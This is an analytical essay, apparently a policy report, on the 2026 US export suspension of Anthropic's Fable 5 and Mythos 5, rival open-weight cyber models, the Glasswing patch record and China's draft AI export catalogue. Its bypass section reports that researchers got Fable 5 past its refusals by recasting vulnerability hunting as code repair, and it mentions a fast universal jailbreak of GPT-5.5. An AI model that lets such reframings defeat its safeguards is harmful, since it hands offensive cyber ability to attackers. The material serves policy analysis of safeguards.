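The company also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the agency's opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes. Both could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were very good but still wanted this gap closed.

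### The dispute over the bypass

The government's public case came mostly from unnamed officials. They argued that the bypass could give ordinary users Mythos-level cyber abilities, and that other companies' models did not reach that level. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Another reported concern was that China could misuse Mythos or copy it through distillation. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a suspected case of access to Mythos, but says it was unclear which organisation was involved or how it gained access.

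Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It distinguished the narrow bypass used in the demonstration from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing, but it expected that someone eventually would.

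Anthropic later reported that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This makes the finding somewhat more serious than the company's first statement suggested. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

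Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's paper before she wrote about it. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an explicit request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary software repair. They still needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code and check that the repair works.

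She also predicted that any attempt to stop the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic blocked the technique, but false alarms increased, which partly supports her prediction. The new classifier may also add little safety, since blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities according to Anthropic's own tests. The classifier is more useful if it stops people from using the technique as a first step toward a more dangerous bypass.

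### Outside experts and their interests

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and said the bypass only enabled secure code review.

Stamos' letter goes further than Anthropic's defence, because it implies that even a universal bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have added fairly little. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and that the safeguards keep this ability from users of Fable 5. On that view, a universal bypass would be dangerous, so the company's defence depends on the reported bypass having been narrow.

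Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports nearly 150 signatures on the letter. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. The signatures show how much security professionals wanted access to the models, but they are not independent checks of the bypass.

Many of these people also had an interest in the outcome. Fortune (2026) identifies Stamos as an executive at Corridor, a cybersecurity startup, and Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos among the letter's supporters. Such companies can use strong models to secure their own software or products. Moussouris' company sells help managing vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had chosen to share the paper with her. She also serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which she was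 criticising. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and filed paperwork to go public.

The order had less outside support, and the clearest example of it was a legal argument. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export attorney Dilyn Loveless, presents the government's case as one of two possible readings. Export controls have long covered intangible technology and software, and on that reading an advanced AI model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they exist to govern. This supports the government's power to act if the bypass was dangerous, but does not establish that it was.

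### Which baseline fits the bypass

Anthropic and officials were partly comparing different things. Anthropic measured what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, while officials worried about what someone might obtain from it with a broader bypass. In both cases, the marginal risk depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the reported bypass added | What a universal bypass could add |
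|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with its safeguards working | Some routine security work that the model normally refuses | Most or all of Mythos 5's cyber ability |
| GPT-5.5 | Nothing, if the company's tests are right | Uncertain, but possibly a large gain |
| Open-weight models | Nothing, if the company's tests are right | A large gain |

Comparing the bypassed Fable 5 with the same model under working safeguards shows that the safeguards failed, at least in a minor way. This is the right comparison for an engineer deciding what to repair, but it cannot show whether attackers gained anything, because they had alternatives to Fable 5.

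GPT-5.5 is a better baseline for attackers willing to use another closed service. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in May that security testing had found GPT-5.5 nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws as April's Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that experts at AISI found a universal bypass of its safeguards in six hours. If that bypass still worked in June, a skilled attacker could get substantial help from GPT-5.5 without Fable 5. However, OpenAI may have fixed it by then, and Mythos 5 was a newer model than the Mythos Preview used in the comparison.

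An open-weight baseline matters most for attackers who want to avoid monitoring. Kimi K2.7's success on the tasks from Amazon's report suggests that these attackers could get the same help from a private copy, which no provider would monitor. This result comes from Anthropic, so it would be more convincing if CAISI or AISI had repeated it. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the account doesn't include the results. If those tests uncovered a broader bypass than Amazon's, Anthropic's comparison would not cover the main danger.

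On the public evidence, the reported bypass added little or nothing to what attackers could already do. The government's stronger argument was that someone might find a universal bypass. This was still possible when Fable 5 returned, because the new classifier addressed only the behaviour in one report. The 18-day suspension could permanently reduce this risk only if defenders used the time to repair systems, or if the negotiations led to better protection against bypasses in general.

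There is little public evidence of such repairs. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's explanation for ending the controls, which mentions the "diversion risks" the models now presented but no improvement in national systems. Agencies may have made improvements they could not discuss. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to find and fix flaws.

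The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is a weaker reason for including Mythos 5 in the order, because only vetted partners could use Mythos 5 and they were allowed to do work that Fable 5 blocked. The concern about Chinese access is a better reason, but removing the suspected organisation would have been a narrower response. Anthropic had apparently done this before, since a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm at the government's request.

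Some defenders could have used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version that OpenAI began offering to vetted security teams in May. This reduces the estimated harm from losing Mythos 5, though a team would have had to get OpenAI's approval and adapt its work to another model.

### A scale for judging bypasses

After the restoration, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for settling such arguments. It grades a bypass from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors consider how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily someone could discover it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other factors.

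The reported bypass of Fable 5 would probably score 0 on this scale if Anthropic's tests are right. The scoring therefore incorporates Anthropic's side of the dispute. That does not make the scale wrong, because marginal risk is the gain over existing tools, but the government would still need its own tests of the alternatives.

The proposal also shows the problem with a moving baseline. In Anthropic's example, someone tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. The bypass would have received a high grade then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would receive a 0 today because every scanner detects it. A 0 is sensible for Log4Shell because defenders have had years to repair their systems. It would be less sensible for a flaw that other AI models learned to find last week, since many systems would still be vulnerable.

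Fable 5's classifiers use a similar comparison. Anthropic wants them to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, but considers finding the rest lower risk. When a rival releases a more capable model, Anthropic may therefore reclassify some high-risk work as lower risk. An open-weight release could lead to looser safeguards on a closed model, as well as giving attackers an alternative to it.

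### GLM-5.2 as a substitute

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the directive. Its developers must have trained it before the suspension, so the timing was a coincidence, but the release gave users a new open-weight model just as Fable 5 became unavailable.

GLM-5.2 was a plausible replacement for Fable 5 in many everyday jobs because it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' general index, against Fable 5's 60. But models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in a particular field. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, while Mythos 5 scored 78 percent in Z.AI's comparison. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but its safeguards are supposed to block such work.

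A model that writes good code may still fail at the last stage of an attack. A programmer usually asks a model for software with a known purpose and can test whether it works. An attacker needs the model to find a mistake in software that its developers missed, then get around the protections that stop the mistake from causing harm.

GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks. Opus 4.6 could reproduce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, so GLM-5.2 probably could too. Attackers did not need it for that, because Kimi K2.7 and many closed models could also do it. The release of GLM-5.2 therefore made almost no difference to the value of blocking the reported bypass. It also left most of the gap to Mythos 5 in place. GLM-5.2 mattered mainly for work harder than the demonstration but below the level of Mythos 5, which people could now do with a better model on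 private machines.

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell during the suspension and GLM's rose, but these shifts are weak evidence about danger, because customers also choose a model for its price, speed or writing style. A company that moved its customer-service chatbot from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 would raise GLM's share without increasing cyber risk.

The suspension could not contain the modest ability that triggered the directive, because that ability had already spread to several companies and to open-weight models. But Mythos 5's ability to build difficult attacks had not reached open-weight models by June, and withholding that ability could still prevent harm.

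### Legal authority and procedure

The quality of the government's procedure doesn't determine whether the suspension reduced risk. Even a lawful and careful order can have little effect if attackers could easily replace the model, and a hasty one can remove a real danger.

The order's legal basis was weak in several respects. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used its power to tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it needs a licence. The rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including close allies.

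A harder legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Under the department's rules, potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Commerce could reply that a user can extract part of a model's ability through distillation. But the essay points out that the deemed-export rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. An Anthropic customer raised some of these arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

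The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can track by serial number. For a closed model, the provider's servers act as a chokepoint, which is why Anthropic could comply within hours. The argument is stronger against controls on public weights such as GLM-5.2's.

The government also acted without a published threshold or a formal test. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process that asks companies to share models that have advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before giving them to other partners (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans*). An early idea for the order was to ban foreign nationals from working on such models, but it never reached a draft. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls,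 told Congress that the action against Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Without a threshold, Anthropic could not know what would satisfy the government. One option was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, which perhaps no developer can do. Failing that, a source told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026), the matter might come down to an "attitude fix". The controls ended on conditions that concerned cooperation and new safeguards, and an outsider cannot tell which was decisive.

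Earlier conflict between the administration and Anthropic made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that this hostility raised serious questions about whether national security was the real reason for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied that the order was connected to earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware. The technical assessment of the bypass should be the same whichever of them is right, but a published test and threshold would have made the decision easier to defend.

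Anthropic's statement supports government power to block a release, as long as that power comes from a statute and the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Transformer similarly accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this version arbitrary.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next model came under similar restrictions before Fable 5 returned. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to a small number of government-approved partners because of its advanced abilities. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. The model was withheld rather than withdrawn, since the public had never had access to it.

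The request matched an official's statement to Axios, the day after Anthropic's shutdown, that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. It came before release, so OpenAI's customers did not lose a service they already used. But the government again chose who could have the model, and OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

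By 3 July, two days after Fable 5 returned, GPT-5.6 Sol was still on hold. OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions with officials but, according to an Axios source, had no insight into the talks that had led to the return of Anthropic's models. It therefore could not easily use Anthropic's settlement as a guide to what the government would accept.

The hold on GPT-5.6 Sol also left users of Fable 5 with fewer replacements during the suspension. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone in late June, attackers and defenders could have switched to a newer closed model. Because only approved partners had access, most attackers and defenders still had to use either older closed models, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, or an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.

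## How rival open models catch up with a restricted one

Restricting a closed model limits access to an ability only until someone else offers it without the same controls. Rivals usually reach a restricted ability through independent training, published research, distillation, or better tools around a weaker model. A restriction slows some of these routes much more than others.

### Four routes to the same ability

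A rival laboratory can train an equally capable model with its own data and chips, so a restriction on access to someone else's model hardly affects it. Announcing a restricted model may even encourage rivals by showing that its abilities are within reach. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many developers would soon have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was then keeping from general release.

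Published research makes independent training cheaper. A paper that explains how a model was built saves others from repeating the developer's failed experiments, even if the weights stay private. A developer can slow rivals by keeping new methods secret, though this makes outside researchers' work somewhat harder, and rivals can still use the methods they have already read about.

A restriction slows distillation most directly, because a rival can't train on answers it can't obtain. The rival can still train on answers it has already collected and on those of other companies' models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had little time to do this, because Fable 5 was open to the public for about three days in June and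 two weeks in July before Kimi K3 launched, though distilled answers could have gone into a late stage of training.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at cyberattacks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. If distillation is the explanation, safeguards on a public model also make its most dangerous abilities harder to copy. A simpler possible explanation is that building attacks is difficult and Moonshot may not have trained its model much for it.

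The last route is to build better software around a weaker model. Such software can choose which code the model examines, run the model many times and check its answers. Restricting another company's model has no effect on this. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, claims to have found three more vulnerabilities in the free operating system FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it with Mythos Preview.

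### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early attempt to hold back a language model. GPT-2 wrote unusually coherent text for its time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In February it published a paper on the model and released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

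Others trained models as large as the full GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. By June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained one, but he decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and less than three months before the full GPT-2 came out. They adapted code that another research group had made public and collected web text in the way OpenAI's paper described. The computing cost about $50,000.

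When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also cited a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish. It was making a marginal-risk argument, with its earlier release as the baseline.

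There is little reason to think OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 prevented much misuse, because the smaller versions had been available for months and OpenAI had found little misuse of them. The delay did give researchers time to study how convincing and how detectable the text was. But GPT-2 is weak evidence about later models. Two graduates with $50,000 of computing could not reproduce a leading model of 2026, and if releasing GPT-2 had been a mistake, the result would have been bad text rather than functional cyberattacks.

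### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It said no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, which could cause severe harm. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* names Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first members. By late May the programme had about 50 partners, and Anthropic had itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

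*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an independent assessment by AISI, described the model as a step up from earlier leading models, with the largest improvement in multi-step attacks. Anthropic withheld models of this class from the public for nine weeks, until it released Fable 5 behind classifiers on 9 June.

### The replication tests

Within days of the announcement, AISLE's founder, Fort, argued that much of the ability was already widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models found the main example, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

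Fort gave these models the one faulty function instead of having them search FreeBSD, and explained what the function does and which data comes from the network. He says this was not a test of finding flaws in a whole program. Narrowing the search to a few dozen lines removes much of the difficulty.

The models also did much worse on the other tests. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and Qwen3 32B classified the faulty code as secure. After a reader objected that the models might report a flaw in any code, Fort ran six of them three times each on the corrected FreeBSD function. Only gpt-oss-120b correctly identified the flaw as fixed in all three runs, and three models reported a flaw every time. None of the models produced the method Mythos Preview had used to turn the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack. Several suggested alternatives,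 but Fort did not test them.

A follow-up, Fort's *System Over Model*, came closer to a real search. It describes a simple program that passes every file in a project to a cheap model and then has the model double-check its own findings. Fort ran the program on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, and it flagged hundreds of possible flaws. He reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All his work with the program, including tests of other models, cost less than $100.

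However, the model that scanned the kernel was GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. Fort tested open-weight models on the Mythos flaw only by giving them the 1,653-line file that contained it. He argues that this makes no difference, because his program examines each file separately and would eventually reach the faulty one. That is a fair point about detection, but it doesn't account for the false alarms from the other files.

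clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher's blog post, reports what happened with more files. The researcher ran Fort's program with two open-weight models on the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. Neither model reported it. Gemma 4 31B imagined a safety check that was not in the code, and gpt-oss-20b gave inconsistent verdicts, so the program discarded the finding.

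| Test | What the open-weight models received | Result on the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with an explanation | Every model found it |
| Fort, follow-up | The whole file | gpt-oss-120b found it in 3 of 3 runs, gpt-oss-20b in 2 and Qwen3-32B in 1 |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | Both models missed it in the first run |

The misses were partly bad luck. When the researcher repeated the scan of the faulty file, Gemma found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and gpt-oss-20b's finding passed the checks in 11 of 14 repeats. False alarms were a more persistent problem. Gemma's first run reported 30 flaws, but the researcher found that only one was real, and it was a different, less important bug. Adding a step to check whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 reports to five. The whole experiment cost about $12.

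At Gemma's rate, scanning all 35,000 kernel files would produce about 21,000 reports, or 3,500 after the extra step. The true number would probably be lower, since code that handles network traffic looks more suspicious than most. A large company could sort through that many reports, and so could a patient attacker, who needs only one that works. But sorting them takes skill, and the model was restricted on the assumption that most attackers lacked it.

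The tests show that cheap open-weight models can recognise some of the flaws Mythos Preview found if they are given the relevant code, and that better tools make these models more useful. People often draw a broader conclusion, but none of the tests had an open-weight model search a whole operating system, and none produced a working attack. Fort's company benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model, but he published the transcripts and the program, which let clearbluejar check his work.

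### Open-weight models on the full attack range

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, tests more of what an attacker would want because the model has to work out a 32-step attack on its own. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in six of ten attempts. The model also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten.

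OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model that also appeared in April, was the first rival to finish The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to finish, succeeding in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had stalled about a third of the way through. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 26 July, 110 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. The true success rate could be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent for Kimi K3, and from 26 to 88 percent for Mythos Preview. If the rates are 10 and 60 percent, an attacker could make up much of the difference by retrying, because ten independent attempts with Kimi K3 would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Retrying would work on an unmonitored network, but on a defended one each failed attack would give the defenders another chance to notice.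 UK AISI and CAISI also point out that the designers deliberately built an attack path into the range, so even a complete success is weak evidence that a model could breach a well-protected company.

By December, the best closed models had moved well beyond this test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger protections and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The published results cover only these closed models, so it is unknown how far an open-weight model would get. An open-weight model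 that fully matched Mythos Preview now would still be far behind the best closed models.

### What defenders did with the time

The value of a head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix before it ends. For Glasswing, most of the figures come from Anthropic.

Anthropic said that by 22 May its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare alone reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it includes only flaws that were fixed. Anthropic gave no total for the number of flaws its partners had fixed.

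The record for open-source software is more detailed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count of all the flaws it had reported by that date. For *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

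| Figures for open-source software | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws only, 22 May (Anthropic) | 6,202 | 530 | 75 |
| All flaws, 22 May (Anthropic and Coopersmith) | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| All flaws, after nearly five months (Garrity) | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |

Even with the higher count, maintainers had patched only 1.6 percent of the possible flaws after nearly five months. That percentage makes the programme look worse than it was, since some findings were false alarms and many others were minor. By May, outside security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated serious, and judged 90.6 percent to be real and 62.4 percent to be serious. Among the flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5 percent serious, while the software's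 maintainers rated 51.3 percent serious. Garrity also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Anthropic had a reason to keep some details secret, because information about an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But that doesn't explain why its dashboard and ledger differ by more than 200 patches.

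Repairs to open-source projects were slow because people had to confirm each flaw, write a report, and design and test a patch, and many of the maintainers are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repaired their own code moved much faster. Anthropic said that in three weeks, customers of a new security product had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Thus a weaker model, used by people who could change the code immediately, led to more recorded repairs than Mythos Preview did in open-source projects.

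A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but neither its figures nor Garrity's show how long installation took. By convention, researchers wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to update. If patching and installation took two weeks and 45 days, users would be protected about 59 days after the maintainer learned of the flaw. To meet that schedule before Kimi K3's weights came out on day 110, the maintainer would have needed the report by day 51, which was 28 May.

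Defenders closed far fewer than the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent out by then, although on that schedule they could have closed all of them in time. The two-week average probably covers only flaws that had already been patched. More than 20,000 other possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Other people were finding some of the same flaws, so keeping them private did not make them safe. The ledger includes 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

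The head start therefore helped somewhat, mostly by giving large organisations time to repair their own software, but most of the vulnerabilities found in open-source software remained unrepaired. Longer restrictions would have helped only as fast as people could work through that backlog. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

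### When a rival cancels a restriction

A rival model cancels a restriction completely only if it meets four conditions, and it can meet some of them months before the others.

A rival open model catches up with a restricted one only if it is as good at the harmful task, and general test scores do not show that. In Z.AI's own tests, for example, GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but not at turning them into attacks. If those results hold up, the release of GLM-5.3's weights made it largely pointless to restrict Mythos-class models to stop people from finding flaws. There was still a reason to restrict them to stop people from building attacks.

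Attackers must also be able to afford to run a rival open model. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so price is no obstacle for anyone willing to use a commercial host. Attackers who want privacy need their own hardware, which for Kimi K3 means at least two linked servers. A model that is cheap per attempt can still be expensive per success. If it succeeds in one attempt out of ten, each success costs ten times the price of an attempt on average.

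A rival model undermines a restriction only if the people being restricted can use it. A model that a government keeps for its own hackers does not help a criminal gang. GPT-5.5 was a partial substitute for Mythos Preview for attackers who could get past its safeguards, while Kimi K3 was a partial substitute for anyone who could rent a server. Restricting Mythos Preview could therefore stop being useful against skilled attackers in April but remain somewhat useful against unskilled ones until July or later.

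Finally, a rival model undoes the restriction's benefit only if it is released before defenders have acted. Attackers cannot use the 271 flaws Mozilla has repaired, however capable the next open-weight model is. For a flaw still in Anthropic's queue, the restriction only delayed attackers. When that delay ends, continuing the restriction only keeps the best tool away from maintainers outside the programme who could be repairing the flaw.

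## Restrictions that reach more than one supplier

Rivals can undo the effect of restricting one model, so a restriction has to cover several suppliers to have a lasting effect. A government can require licences to release or export models, or limit something that many developers or users need, such as chips. In October 2026 China proposed licences that could cover many of the companies behind the leading open-weight models.

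A joint restriction can prevent attacks that a restriction on one developer would not. In the invented example of attackers who make 100 attempts a month, suppose they succeed 8 percent of the time with the best open-weight model already public, and two developers are each about to publish a model that would raise the rate to 10 percent. If only one developer waits five months, attackers use the other's model and the delay prevents nothing. If both wait, the delay prevents 100 × 0.02 × 5 = 10 successful attacks. Attackers would still succeed 40 times in those five months with the model they already have.

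### China's proposed export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The government has revised this catalogue several times since 2001. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets.

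The draft would prohibit the export of six AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes the proposed controls in English. The prohibited technologies include AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include services based on models trained on what China classes as "core data", and high-performance agents for sensitive settings such as defence.

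Companies would need a licence to export AI technology that exceeds certain benchmarks for finding software vulnerabilities. They would also need one to export the core technology of a leading model, including its weights, source code and architecture. This second requirement would apply to any model that meets at least one of three conditions. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) checked Chinese models released by 20 October against these conditions.

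| Condition | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
| "Global leading" level, meaning a place in the world's top ten | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

The ranking can be based on overall performance, a specialised ability, amount of use, safety or training efficiency. As ChinaTalk reads the draft, a developer might need a licence if its model ranks in the top ten on any one of these, even if only for safety or amount of use.

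These conditions identify leading models better than dangerous ones. In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at turning flaws into attacks, but ChinaTalk found no Z.AI model with more than 2 trillion parameters. A new model like GLM-5.3 would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten or matched another entry in the catalogue. Developers could also keep their models just below 2 trillion parameters.

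The Straits Times reports that the size condition applies only to models that are also trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat size and training on important data as separate grounds for requiring a licence, which would make the rule considerably broader.

### How the draft treats open weights

Technology already made public through open-source release or an academic paper would fall outside the controls, so companies could go on supplying the published weights of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. For new open releases, the Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences and other simplified procedures in a question-and-answer statement, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, translates the aim as "immediate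 approval upon filing".

If officials apply the rule this way, a developer would in effect notify the government and then publish. The licence would delay few releases, but the ministry would have a record of each one and a procedure it could tighten later. The licence might not add much to the government's power. Webster (2026) argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that the government could already stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He concluded that officials had not considered the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

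Automatic licences would apply only to technology on the restricted list. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that writes malicious code very well could count as a prohibited technology. If it did, its developer would have no legal way to publish the weights abroad. The firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal thinks it may matter whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for a sensitive use, which would favour a general-purpose model. However, the firm advises companies not to rely on any of the proposed exemptions until the final rules appear.

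Whether a company needs an export licence also depends on how it delivers the model. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an API or an app without a licence, because the weights stay with the provider. A company that installed the model on a foreign customer's servers would need a licence, while one that ran it in its own cloud abroad might get one automatically. Private delivery to one foreign bank could face closer review than publication to the whole world. This makes sense as a way to support open-source development, but it applies the closer review to the release that fewer people could misuse.

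One part of the announcement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. It requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies, and it also covers exports already under way. Companies must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license Chinese technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk suggests that a question on the form about exports without a contract may refer to open releases.

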